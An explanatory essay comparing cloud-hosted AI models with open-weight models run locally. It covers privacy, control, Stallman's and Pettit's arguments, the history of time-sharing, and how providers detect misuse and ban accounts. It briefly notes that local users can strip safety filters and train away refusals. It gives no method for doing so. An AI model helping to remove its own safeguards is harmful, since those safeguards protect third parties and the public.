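# Cloud AI or Local Open-Weight Models: Which Better Serves User Autonomy and Safety

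## Where a model runs and who controls it

People mainly use AI models either by sending requests over the internet to a company that runs a model on its own servers, or by downloading a model and running it on their own computer. The choice affects who else can read a request, who can refuse it, who can change the model or take it away, and whether anyone can step in when a user sets out to do harm. The debate over which is better therefore involves both the independence of users and the protection of everyone else, and people who care about one often don't address the concerns of people who care about the other.

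Suppose a woman's blood test shows low ferritin (a measure of stored iron), and she wants to know what that means before she talks to her doctor. Questions like hers are common. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and the first example it gives is understanding a lab result.

If she asks ChatGPT, her phone encrypts the text and sends it to a data center. Encryption keeps strangers on the network from reading the message, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the company has a readable copy. Her message and the model's reply are then saved in her account. OpenAI keeps both on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. A limited number of authorized staff can access them, and outside firms may receive selected portions for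 labeling and safety work. If she later deletes the chat, it disappears from her screen at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules its own copy for deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from her identity or has security or legal reasons to keep it longer.

To ask the same question on her laptop, she first has to download a model, which is a file of several gigabytes, and a program to run it. When she types her question, the program loads the file into memory and the laptop's processor computes the reply. The question doesn't have to leave the laptop, so she could turn off the wifi beforehand. The only record is whatever the program saves on her disk. But no company can notice a bad answer or correct her copy of the model if doctors find that it misreads iron tests.

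The file on her laptop holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behavior. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Cloud inference happens on servers that the user neither owns nor controls, while local inference happens on hardware that the user controls. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the provider is the company, possibly a different one, that runs it for the user. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets others only send requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, though the training data and code may stay secret.

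Some cases fall in between, such as weights that a developer gives only to approved applicants. Still, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the important break at the point where the public can download the weights. Before then, a developer can update its filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down. Afterward, it can do none of these things to the copies people have downloaded.

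### Open-weight does not mean local

"Open-weight" and "local" are different properties, though people often treat them as one. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One*, a 2026 essay on large language models (LLMs), distinguishes them using traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. In one week of August 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) there, compared with fewer than 10 trillion for American models. All of that traffic ran in data centers, so the figures show that open-weight models are popular but don't measure how many people run them at home.

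A closed model can also run on the user's own device. Apple announced two such models in June 2026, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), alongside three larger ones that run on servers. Google's Chrome browser includes a small model called Gemini Nano. In both cases the weights are on the user's disk, but the maker supplies them for use through its own software and decides what that software does.

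Combining the two properties, and counting rented machines separately, gives five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Who can refuse a request | Who can alter the model | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model in the cloud | The provider, its contractors, and authorities that can compel them | The provider, through training and filters | The provider | The provider |
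| Open-weight model run by a third party | The host, and authorities that can compel it | The developer, through training; the host, through filters | The host, for everyone who uses its service | The host, though the user may find the same model elsewhere |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | The user, and possibly the machines' owner | The developer, through training that the user can undo | The user | The machines' owner, though the user can keep a copy of the weights |
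| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | The user | The developer, through training that the user can undo | The user | Nobody from a distance |
| Closed model built into a device | The user, and the maker if its software sends them out | The maker, through training and filters | The maker, through updates | The maker, sometimes because of a regulator |

Commercial labels can make it unclear which row a customer is in. Amazon's cloud business lets customers reserve capacity for a closed model by the hour, which looks like renting a machine, but the customer cannot access the weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers companies "self-hosted" environments for its programming tool Claude Code. The work session runs on the customer's own computers, but Anthropic still handles inference. Both offerings belong in the first row. In the third row, the owner of a rented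 machine may be able to access the data on it unless sealed hardware prevents that.

The last row is the least intuitive because the computing happens on the user's own device. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* followed up a complaint by the computer scientist Alexander Hanff in May 2026. Its reporter found the Gemini Nano weights on a Mac, deleted them, and saw them return a few minutes later. Hanff had overlooked a Chrome setting that stops the downloads. Google said it had begun rolling out that setting in February. The user can therefore get rid of the model, but only through a setting Google chose to provide, and Chrome installed the model without asking.

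A built-in model's maker can also restrict what its owner does with it. Apple adds separate guardrail models that check for sensitive content, and in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, an app developer describes one of them blocking a harmless sporting name. This single report doesn't show how often that happens. Access also depends on the maker. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple announced that iPhones and iPads in the European Union would not get its new assistant with that year's software, while Macs there would. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, under which regulators wanted rival assistants to have the same access to the device. This is Apple's side of a dispute with the European Commission in which the owners of the affected devices had no say.

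### User autonomy

User autonomy here means a user's ability to decide what to do with a model without being observed or needing someone else's permission. It has four parts, and an arrangement can do well on one and badly on another.

One issue is privacy, meaning who else can see what the user types and what the model returns. Another is control over the model's behavior, including the ability to keep it the same. Claude Code users learned in August 2026 that they had little of this control. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* reports that a developer reading logs noticed the tool was sending "low" where users had chosen "high", which the published list of changes didn't mention, and that an Anthropic engineer then confirmed the company was running an experiment on its servers. Someone with the weights on disk can compute a digital fingerprint of the file to check that it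 hasn't changed.

The third part is continuity of access. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, complains that providers frequently retire versions their customers rely on. The fourth is a practical ability to leave. Being able to close an account at any time doesn't help users much if no other service will do the job, or if they can't take years of saved conversations with them. Open weights make leaving easier even for people who never run a model themselves, because several hosts can offer the same one.

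Having the weights does not give a user complete control, either. Remiddi (2026), in *Local AI Is Not Enough*, points out that running a model at home changes where inference happens, but not how the developer trained the model or who decides what its successor will be like. The woman with the blood test can keep her copy forever, but she can't find out from it which medical texts the developer trained it on.

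### Interference and domination

Most users of cloud services rarely encounter these powers. The provider answers the question about ferritin, nobody at the company looks at it, and the account stays open, so it is fair to ask what such a user has lost.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even when no one interferes with them. This contrasts with a familiar view, associated with Isaiah Berlin, that people are free to the extent that others leave them alone. Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. As Prospect retells it, Nora's husband denies her nothing and does not interfere with her choices, yet he has tremendous power over her, and it seems wrong to call her free. Pettit belongs to a republican tradition that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understands liberty as "non-domination or independence from arbitrary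 power". His definition of domination, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* quotes from his 1997 book *Republicanism*, requires only that one party hold "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis" over another, even if it never uses that power.

By this standard, a provider that can read, refuse or alter a user's requests, or cut off access, at will has power over that user even if it has always treated them well. The comparison with Nora is limited because she lost her home and her children by leaving, while a chatbot customer can often open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. The chance to leave belongs in the definition of autonomy because it shrinks the other three powers, though it doesn't remove them. Power is arbitrary when its holder need not answer for it, give reasons or consider the interests of those under it, so a law that forced providers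 to give notice, explain a ban and hear an appeal would reduce domination even though every request still went to the company's servers. Pettit's idea therefore favors local models, but it doesn't make them the only remedy.

### Stallman's objection to other people's servers

Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the Free Software Foundation, accepts no such compromise. In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, he objects to "service as a software substitute", which means using someone else's service instead of running your own copy of a program. He argues that if you could do an activity without contacting anyone else's machine, given all the necessary programs and data and computers as powerful as you like, then the computing is your own and you ought to control it. Translating a text is your own computing in this sense, and by the same reasoning so is getting an explanation of a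 blood test. Buying from a shop is not, because the shop has to take part.

Stallman argues that the harm comes from the structure of the service and doesn't require bad intentions. Users have to hand over their data to get the result, so the operator obtains what spyware would have collected. The operator can also replace the software at any moment, which has the same effect as a back door into the user's own computer. Free software on the server gives the operator control over that software but gives the customer none. This counts against the second row of the table, though Stallman grants that publishing server software lets skilled users set up their own servers. A rented server counts as the user's own if the user decides what software it runs, though data there is less secure than at home.

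In 2023 Stallman applied all this to language models in an exchange on the mailing lists of Emacs, a free text editor. One participant pointed out that some models need more memory than most people's computers have. Stallman called this unfortunate but said that it "does not alter the injustice" (quoted in Radchenko, 2023, *Is ChatGTP SaaSS?*). Radchenko suggested that ChatGPT might escape the objection because OpenAI trained its models on users' conversations. Chatting with it would then resemble editing Wikipedia, where contributors take part in a shared project and the computing belongs to the project. The analogy is weak because someone asking about her iron levels isn't trying to improve a product, and a good deal of use no longer contributes to training. OpenAI, for example, excludes connected medical records and the conversations that draw on them from training, whatever the user's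 settings.

Downloadable weights do not fully satisfy the free-software movement either. Stallman (2023) argued that weights should carry a free license because they help control how a system behaves, but the released models he had heard of came with restrictions on use. The Free Software Foundation's slides for a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a conference of free-software developers, also call for free training data, so that users could retrain a model from scratch. Few models come close, but sicpers.info's *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies* names one, Apertus, whose weights, data and training process are all open, and argues that Stallman's worry about hosted models does not apply to it.

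Stallman accurately describes the powers of a server's operator, and the Claude Code episode is close to what he warned about. His rule is harder to accept, because it requires a person without a capable computer to go without an explanation of her test or help build a free replacement. It is also based only on the user's interests, and some users want a model in order to hurt someone.

### Oversight, and safety for whom

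Oversight is the ability to see what a model or its user is doing and to intervene. Providers oversee users when they scan requests and close accounts. Regulators, auditors and customers can oversee providers, but usually with much less information, as with the developer who had to infer a changed setting from logs. Moving a model to a laptop ends the provider's oversight of the user and lets the user see far more of what is running.

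Safety means protecting three groups of people from harm. Users can suffer from bad medical advice or a leaked record. Third parties are particular people whom a user might injure, such as a victim of fraud or stalking. The public is at risk of large-scale harm. Raffel, who would like people to move to local models, names cyberattacks and biological weapons as the dangers, and concedes that open-weight models are considerably easier to misuse because they run without a provider's filters and users can train away their refusals.

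Storing chats can help a company protect some people, but it can also expose others' private information. ChatGPT has a temporary mode whose chats do not appear in the user's history, and the woman with the blood test might well choose it, particularly if the test were for HIV. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Another user might use the same mode to ask how much of a drug would kill a relative without showing up afterward, and a stored copy lets the company examine the exchange if its systems flag it. The company can't know in advance which chats will matter, so it may keep hers as well as his. As long as her copy exists, a thief could steal it or a court could demand it. If both of them ran models on their own laptops, no company would hold her test result or be able to notice his question.

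## Time-sharing, and why users moved to their own computers

In the 1960s and 1970s, many people used computers that belonged to somebody else. They typed at a terminal connected by telephone line to a large machine in another building or city. During the 1980s this business, known as time-sharing, lost most of its customers to smaller machines that they or their employers owned. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, compared today's AI to time-sharing in a June 2025 talk. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* summarizes his argument that powerful machines are again expensive and centralized, and that everyone else has only a thin client, a device that does little computing of its own. The comparison suggests that people will leave cloud AI for models of their own once the hardware allows it, but whether they do depends partly on why users left time-sharing.

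### One processor, many terminals

Early computers usually ran jobs in batches. A programmer handed in a program, operators ran it along with others, and the results came back later. John McCarthy, who initiated MIT's time-sharing work, recalls in *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983) that he began thinking about an alternative around 1955. He imagined an operating system (the program that manages a computer's other programs) that would let each user behave "as though he were in sole control of a computer".

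Time-sharing works because people are much slower than processors. Suppose ten users press return at the same moment. Nine have jobs that need a minute of processing, and the tenth only wants to rename a file, which takes a twentieth of a second. In a queue, the tenth person might wait nine minutes. If the computer instead works on each job for a tenth of a second, saves its place and moves to the next, the file is renamed within about a second. The nine long jobs all finish after about nine minutes, so the processor does no more work for these users than before, and slightly less once switching time is counted. But short requests finish fast enough for a person to work interactively, and the processor can serve others while that person thinks.

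MIT first demonstrated its Compatible Time-Sharing System in November 1961 and was running it on two IBM 7094 computers by the mid-1960s. Robert Fano, who led the university's time-sharing program, Project MAC, described the system in *The Computer Utility and the Community* (1967). The program received funding from the Defense Department. About 180 teletypewriters in offices, laboratories and some homes could dial either computer. Each computer could serve up to 30 people at once and usually answered within a few seconds if a request needed less than two seconds of processing. When too many people were working, a monitoring program cut some of them off and saved their interrupted work.

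Users' private programs and data filled most of the disk. The system required a password at the start of each session and switched off the teletypewriter's printer while the user typed it, so that nobody could read the password on the paper. The owner of a file could use the "permit" command to open it to named colleagues, to everyone, or to everyone except a named person.

Each group of users had a quota of computer time and storage. A supervisor divided the quota among the group's members, authorized new members, could change their passwords, and received a daily report of how much each had used. Users therefore had much less than the sole control McCarthy described.

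In return, users got access to each other's work. More than half of the system's roughly 100 commands began as programs that users had written for themselves. An editorial board reviewed programs submitted for general use, much as a journal reviews papers. The average Project MAC user had 34 private files and 27 links to other people's files. This surprised Fano, because programmers had rarely used other people's programs before. He thought they now took the trouble to make their work usable by others because sharing had become so easy.

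### The economic case for a computer utility

Computers were expensive, and so were the few people who could run them, but a company that couldn't afford to buy a computer or hire operators could rent both. Grosch's law, which Herb Grosch proposed in 1953, also made sharing look like the only sensible way to buy computing. It holds that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost, so a computer that costs twice as much is four times as powerful.

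If a $1 million computer has one unit of power, a $2 million computer has four. Four companies that each buy the smaller machine spend $4 million in total for four units. If they share the larger machine, they get the same four units for $2 million, or $500,000 each. The cost of a unit of power is *C*/*P* = 1/(*kC*), so it halves whenever the price of the machine doubles. By this rule, a small computer for one person is one of the most expensive ways to buy computing power, per unit. Kenneth Knight analyzed computer rental prices and performance for the years 1951 to 1963 and found that the rule held for both commercial and scientific work.

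Time-sharing suggested the idea of a "computer utility", a company that would sell computing as power companies sell electricity. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* collects forecasts for this business. Manley Irwin, an economist at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote in 1966 that people expected data centers to sell computing power to the general public within a decade. General Electric, an early leader in the business, assumed that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power plant. When it sold most of its computer operations to Honeywell in 1970, it kept its US and Canadian time-sharing division.

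The revenue forecasts were just as bold. Business Week forecast that time-sharing would grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion in five years. Datapro's *All About Computer Time-Sharing Services* (1970), a guide for business customers, put 1968 revenue much higher, at $70 million, but still forecast around $2 billion in 1975, nearly thirty times as much.

Grosch's law covers the cost of the computer but not the cost of connecting users to it. At MIT, where most terminals were on campus, terminals and communications made up about a fifth of the cost of running the system. Paul Baran, an engineer whose work at the RAND Corporation helped lay the foundations of the internet, reported in *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (1968) that communications made up more than half the system cost in some planned utilities. If that were true of the four companies above,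 each would pay more than $500,000 for the lines on top of $500,000 for its share of the computer, and buying the small machines would have been cheaper.

### Private files on somebody else's machine

The first big public argument about centralized computing was over a government database. A 1965 proposal for a National Data Center would have put statistics from many US federal agencies under central management to help social scientists. The House Committee on Government Operations held hearings on the privacy risks in July 1966. *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) quotes the writer Vance Packard, who told the committee that people fall to some extent "under the control of the machine's managers". Baran, who also testified, worried more about what would happen when many remote-access systems were connected to one another.

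Baran proposed a list of safeguards, which the blog post *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) reproduces. He wanted operators to encrypt communication lines and stored files, though only well enough to make eavesdropping more trouble than it was worth. Outside auditors would make random checks for secret entrances that a programmer had left in the software. The system would record who asked for what and alert a human operator if one file received too many inquiries. The operator would then report suspected misuse to the authorities. Baran urged the industry to adopt these safeguards itself before "Big Brother" forced it to.

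In discussing the proposed data center, which was never built, Congressman Horton asked Baran whether a law could require a computer that released only statistics and nothing about individuals. Baran said it might be possible if you already knew every question you would want to ask in the future. Otherwise, you had to keep the raw information. He thought designers could make abuse difficult, but he wouldn't call any system foolproof.

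Fano took up the same worry for commercial services. A computer that helped people with their affairs would need to know about them, and records of their purchases and banking could amount to a description of their lives. He also imagined an office system that would collect information from employees while helping them and keep it for whoever might want it later. He didn't object to this, and he thought a well-designed computer could protect privacy better than clerks do, because it can follow elaborate procedures quickly and without lapses. But a company selling computer time might not bother with adequate safeguards, and an ordinary customer had no way to tell. Fano therefore suggested that somebody certify computer systems and recheck them periodically, as inspectors do with bridges and buildings. He added that an intruder who altered a program or deleted a record might do a person more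 harm than a loss of privacy would.

He left open whether computer utilities would become monopolies. Power companies tend toward monopoly because a second set of wires down the same street is wasteful, but computer utilities could all use the existing telephone lines. Customers would want to reach every bank and store they dealt with, but separate companies could connect their systems, as banks accept one another's checks. Fano distinguished four businesses that might or might not be competitive: making the computers, carrying the messages, operating the service and publishing programs. In *The Coming Computer Utility*, Baran (1967) called for professional licensing to protect privacy, free exchange between systems, and an end to rules that favored large companies. One such rule let a single company combine its traffic on an expensive line but barred separate customers from doing the same.

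Fano was right to separate the four businesses. Operating the service stayed competitive, and Datapro's *All About Time-Sharing and Remote Computing Services* (1981) reported that no company had more than 7 percent of the market. Manufacturing was much more concentrated, with IBM making between 69 and 80 percent of computer sales every year from 1961 to 1967. A manufacturer could also hinder a new service by refusing to sell it a computer. According to the Computer History Museum's *Tymshare, Inc*, two General Electric engineers who founded a time-sharing company in 1964 planned to run it on a General Electric computer, but General Electric refused to sell them one because they would compete with its own service.

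Fano ended by saying that people could use computers to assist individuals, or organizations could use them to gain better control over individuals, in which case computers might become the pillars of a "1984" world. He thought society could choose between these uses because computers had already become cheap enough that using them efficiently no longer had to come first. Cheaper computers later hurt the industry he was describing.

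### How commercial time-sharing declined

Remote computing, which included time-sharing, was a large and fast-growing industry around 1980. In 1981 Datapro found that it was growing at about 22 percent a year. Its five largest companies took in roughly $1.4 billion in 1979 and held 26 percent of the market, which implies a total of around $5.5 billion. That total also includes jobs that customers sent in to run as batches and some unrelated services, so it can't be compared directly with the forecasts of 1970. Even so, the figures don't support the account in History of Computer Communications, which treats time-sharing as a false hope by the early 1970s because telephone charges made it unprofitable to serve terminals more than about a hundred miles away. Networks such as Tymshare's Tymnet had reduced the distance problem by letting customers in many cities dial a nearby number.

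The service was expensive, and companies sometimes set prices without much analysis. The founders of National CSS, another time-sharing company, told the Computer History Museum (2009) that they had set theirs over dinner one night. They charged about $10 to store 120,000 bytes, which they remembered as two or three times what it cost them, and then "threw in" an hourly charge for being connected. One founder remembered $5 an hour and another $10. Even at $5, someone who spent three hours a day at a terminal for 20 working days would owe $300 for the connection, before paying for any processing or storage.

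Other costs were harder to foresee. Datapro gave a typical storage price of $0.20 a month per 1,000 characters, so a file of 10,000 customer records at 80 characters each cost $160 a month to keep available. Communications could easily be the largest expense. Customers had to rent telephone lines with a capacity of at least 4,800 bits per second, but their teletypewriters sent only 110 to 1,200, so at least three quarters of the capacity went unused.

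Customers then left in stages as hardware became cheaper. Between 1968 and 1972, ninety-one new companies introduced minicomputers, machines small enough for a single department to buy. At the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009), Mike Wyman of Interactive Data Corporation recalled that departments with no need to connect to anyone else bought a minicomputer and worked locally. By the early 1980s, IBM's time-sharing software was good enough for a company to run on its own mainframe (a large central computer) without much trouble. Far more people also knew how to operate such systems, so customers no longer had to rent a time-sharing company's staff along with its machines.

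Personal computers took most of what remained of the time-sharing business. They ran on microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip and became cheap enough that nobody had to worry about leaving them idle. This undid the economic case for the computer utility. Ann Hardy, who wrote Tymshare's operating system, told the workshop that Grosch's law "was repealed". Norm Hardy, also of Tymshare, gave the example of a program that needed a megabyte of memory, which was expensive at mainframe prices but which an ordinary user could soon afford on a desktop machine.

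Nick Rawlings of National CSS put more weight on software. His company had been selling word processing and spreadsheets over telephone lines. Then customers could buy Lotus 1-2-3, a popular spreadsheet program, and run it themselves, so they had no reason to pay "even five bucks an hour to connect".

*Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) likewise describes time-sharing as a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolete. By 1975, Tymshare was handling about 450,000 sessions a month, according to the Computer History Museum. McDonnell Douglas bought the company in 1984. The workshop's participants dated the worst of the decline to the middle or end of the 1980s. Companies that sold access to data lasted better than those that sold computer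 time, because customers still needed a source of current financial data. Wyman said in 2009 that Interactive Data Corporation, one of the companies selling data, was doing better than ever.

### Cost and the wish for control

Some people had wanted their own computers for reasons other than the price of a connection. Ted Nelson, an early advocate of hypertext (text with links), published *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* in 1974. According to a July 2008 essay in Communications of the ACM that mentions the book, part of the personal computer's appeal was the promise of "liberating" programs and data from the central computing center. Hobbyists in groups such as California's Homebrew Computer Club built their own machines at home. Steve Wozniak, a member who later co-founded Apple, had learned on time-sharing terminals at school. But cost was also one of his reasons for building Apple's first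 computer, according to Quartz, because terminals were expensive.

Business customers cared much more about cost than about liberation. When Datapro asked users in 1981 to rank eight considerations in choosing a service, cost came first, data security sixth and control procedures seventh. Of the 42 who described their plans, 16 expected to move some of their work in-house and seven all of it, though 18 planned to use remote services more. The "loss of control" that Datapro's report lists among the drawbacks of time-sharing refers to managers losing control of the bill because employees found the terminals so easy to use.

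The survey had only 57 respondents, all of whom had chosen to use a remote service, so it missed anyone who had refused on principle. Datapro pointed out that some respondents may have ranked security low because they kept sensitive work on their own computers.

The timing is better evidence of why users left. Nelson's book came out in 1974, and the time-sharing industry was still growing quickly seven years later. It collapsed when people could buy a cheap computer with a good spreadsheet. A desire for independence helps explain who built the first personal computers and why they were so keen, but most customers left time-sharing because they could get the same work done for less money.

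The two motives are hard to separate completely, because cheap computing is a kind of freedom. Someone paying by the hour hesitates to try an idea that will probably fail, while someone who owns the machine can waste as much computing as they like. Fano had noticed the same effect when programmers moved from batch processing to time-sharing and became more imaginative because failure set them back less. Wyman remembered time-sharing as the first step that let ordinary people use a computer without going through their company's data-processing department, but by the next decade the time-sharing services had become the central authority. Many customers who left them also moved only to their employer's minicomputer, which freed the company from an outside supplier but changed little for the employee at the terminal.

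Users later went back to central servers, which suggests that independence was not what they mainly wanted. The move took several attempts. MIT Technology Review's *Just Another Online Fad--or the Biggest Revolution Since the Internet?* (2009) lists the "network computers" of the 1990s, simple machines that displayed programs running on a server, among the failures. Cloud computing succeeded once the internet was fast and nearly everywhere. Rawlings, who had watched the personal computer destroy his old business, told the workshop that he hated being his own computer operator, making backups and managing software versions. He had moved his email from his own machine to Google, which stored it for free, restored it when he lost it and let him read it from anywhere.

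### How far the comparison with AI holds

The economics of time-sharing carry over fairly well to cloud AI. A cloud provider spreads the cost of its processors over many customers, as a time-sharing company did, and saves more because a server can work on many people's requests in a single pass through the weights. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, argue that computing could shift to personal machines again. Computing per unit of power doubled about every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, and they point out that personal computers only had to meet their users' needs on the power available to a personal machine, not outperform mainframes. That was enough for spreadsheets, because an accountant whose budget already adds up gains little from a faster computer. Explaining a blood test may similarly gain little from a better model once a local one can do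 it well. Programmers still find uses for every improvement in the best models, so the standard a local model must meet for them keeps rising.

The old worries about central records also apply to cloud AI, and they fit it better than they fitted time-sharing. Datapro's customers mostly used remote services for budgets, engineering and accounts, whereas people tell chatbots about their health and marriages, and reveal more when they answer the chatbot's questions. That exchange is close to the office system Fano imagined.

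Customers of both kinds of service also depend on a company whose interests differ from theirs. Datapro warned that the crowded hours that frustrated users were often the most profitable for the supplier, and that standard contracts disclaimed liability if the service failed. It advised customers to check that a supplier was financially sound and to agree in writing on who would own any programs the supplier wrote for them. Customers who had written their own programs in a common language could expect to switch suppliers fairly easily.

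Unlike ChatGPT users, that last group could run their own programs on the supplier's computer. Computer History Museum's *ITCHP (Information Technology Corporate Histories Project) report by industry sector* describes time-sharing companies as giving customers access to powerful computers so that they could run their applications themselves. Many customers did use the supplier's software, but an engineer could also write a program, run it on Tymshare's computer and know exactly what it was supposed to do. The engineer was therefore more like someone running an open-weight model on a rented machine than someone using a closed one. Leaving was also easier, because a person with a new desktop computer could write a program for it or buy one in a store. Hardly anyone can train a capable model at home, so people who want to run AI on their own machines need a developer willing to publish its weights.

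Time-sharing companies also had little reason to care what a calculation was for. They tracked usage to bill customers and prevent overloads, and they tried to keep intruders out. Fano worried about vandalism, snooping in other people's files and tampering with accounts. Ann Hardy, who handled security at Tymshare, had to deal with users who tried to crash the company's computers and often succeeded. All of these were offenses against the service or its other customers. Baran's proposed alarms would have gone off when someone made suspicious requests for a file, but not when a customer used their own data to plan a crime against a stranger.

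An engineer who moved a bridge calculation from Tymshare to a desktop computer in 1985 therefore put nobody in danger. The computer would run any program its owner supplied, but an owner who wanted to break into a bank's network or grow a pathogen had to know how already. A language model contains some of that knowledge and can explain it to a person who has none, which is why even Raffel worries about the misuse of local models. Time-sharing companies had never offered protection against this kind of misuse, so the move to personal computers didn't remove any.

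## How cloud providers detect misuse and ban accounts

A company that runs a language model has more reason to care what customers do with the answers than a time-sharing company had to care what its customers' calculations were for. OpenAI and Anthropic both look for misuse, ban accounts and report some users to the authorities. Both also publish figures on this work, but these are a much better measure of how often the companies act than of how much harm they prevent.

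### From a message to a ban

Someone who asks ChatGPT how much of a common heart drug is fatal might be a nurse, a crime novelist, a parent whose child has got into the medicine cabinet, a person considering suicide or a person planning to poison a relative. They could all use the same words, so the provider has to look at more than the wording.

The developer builds the first safeguard into the model's weights by training it to refuse requests for help with violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes other checks that run outside the model. Many are classifiers, programs that estimate how likely text or an image is to belong to a category such as threats or self-harm. OpenAI also lets other companies use one of its classifiers in their own products. OpenAI's *Moderation* explains that these companies can use the classifier's scores to filter content, send a request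 for review or take action against an account.

Providers can find known child abuse images more directly. A program computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of images investigators have already identified. Hash matching can't find new images, so OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to look for uncataloged abuse material.

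Some dangers become visible only over time. A question about a drug is more worrying if the same person said the previous evening that they hated the relative who takes it. OpenAI's systems therefore look for patterns within long conversations and across separate ones, and its models can receive short safety summaries of what a user said earlier. OpenAI rated the factual accuracy of these summaries at 4.34 out of 5 on average in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some contain mistakes about the user.

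When the automatic systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff may review it along with the surrounding messages. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case to someone more senior or decide that the user broke the rules. OpenAI typically warns the user or stops the model from answering, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior". When it does ban someone, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

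If a user seems likely to hurt someone, a second group of OpenAI reviewers investigates further, and the company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Reports of child sexual abuse material go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse that reviews them and passes them to the police.

The automatic part of this process also screens the question from the woman who asked about her ferritin. It would almost certainly not flag her question, and no employee would have a reason to read it.

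### Why one detector is not enough

Serious misuse is rare, so it is hard to detect without accusing many innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 conversation in 10,000 is abusive, and that a fairly good classifier catches 90 percent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest.

In a million conversations, 100 are abusive and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 harmless conversations. That makes about 11 false alarms for each true one. The chance that a flagged conversation is really abusive is

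(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8 percent. If the company banned everyone the classifier flagged, 92 percent of its bans would be wrong.

A second stage of review can greatly reduce the share of actions that are wrong. Suppose reviewers read all 1,090 flagged conversations, recognize 90 percent of the abusive ones and mistake 1 percent of the harmless ones for abuse. They would confirm 81 true cases and about 10 false ones, so roughly one action in nine would be wrong. However, the company would miss 19 out of 100 abusive conversations instead of 10. The improvement also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the classifier, and a novelist's realistic murder scene might fool both.

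Review on this scale also takes a lot of people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If each had just one conversation a week, the imaginary classifier would flag about 870,000 of them. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 1,800 full-time reviewers. The real team seems to be far smaller. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages assigned to it. A provider can reduce this work by running more automatic checks before staff review, or by flagging only the conversations with the highest scores. Flagging fewer conversations spares more innocent users but lets more abuse through.

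### What the published figures count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In that period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 230 a day. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page by No AI Lockout, which campaigns for banned users, gives much lower Anthropic figures for the previous half-year.

| Anthropic's enforcement | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
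|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 3% | 11% |

Anthropic's 11.4 million bans don't measure how many harms it prevented. It bans people for breaking any of several sets of rules, including limits on which countries it serves, and it doesn't divide the total by reason. Someone who writes a cover letter with Claude from an unsupported country could count as much as someone who uses it to write ransomware. One person may also open hundreds of accounts, and some bans come after the harm has occurred. The number of bans rose nearly eightfold in six months, but that could reflect more abuse, better detection, more customers or a purge of automated accounts.

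The appeals don't give an error rate either. The 42,000 successful ones equal 0.4 percent of bans, but that is the error rate only if everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won. About 96 percent of bans drew no appeal. If those bans were wrong as often as the contested ones, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. Neither assumption is plausible. People who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but many may not bother when they can open an account with a competitor, and spammers lose nothing by appealing. Reviewers can also get an appeal wrong. The figures do show that Anthropic reversed tens of thousands of its own bans in half a year, and that the share of appeals it granted more than tripled.

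Child-safety reports are easier to interpret because they all concern one kind of abuse. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About 84 percent, or 12,614, came from matching uploads against known images, the simplest technique in the process, which relies on people elsewhere having already identified the images. The classifier for new images produced 2,018 reports, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or an immediate risk to a child.

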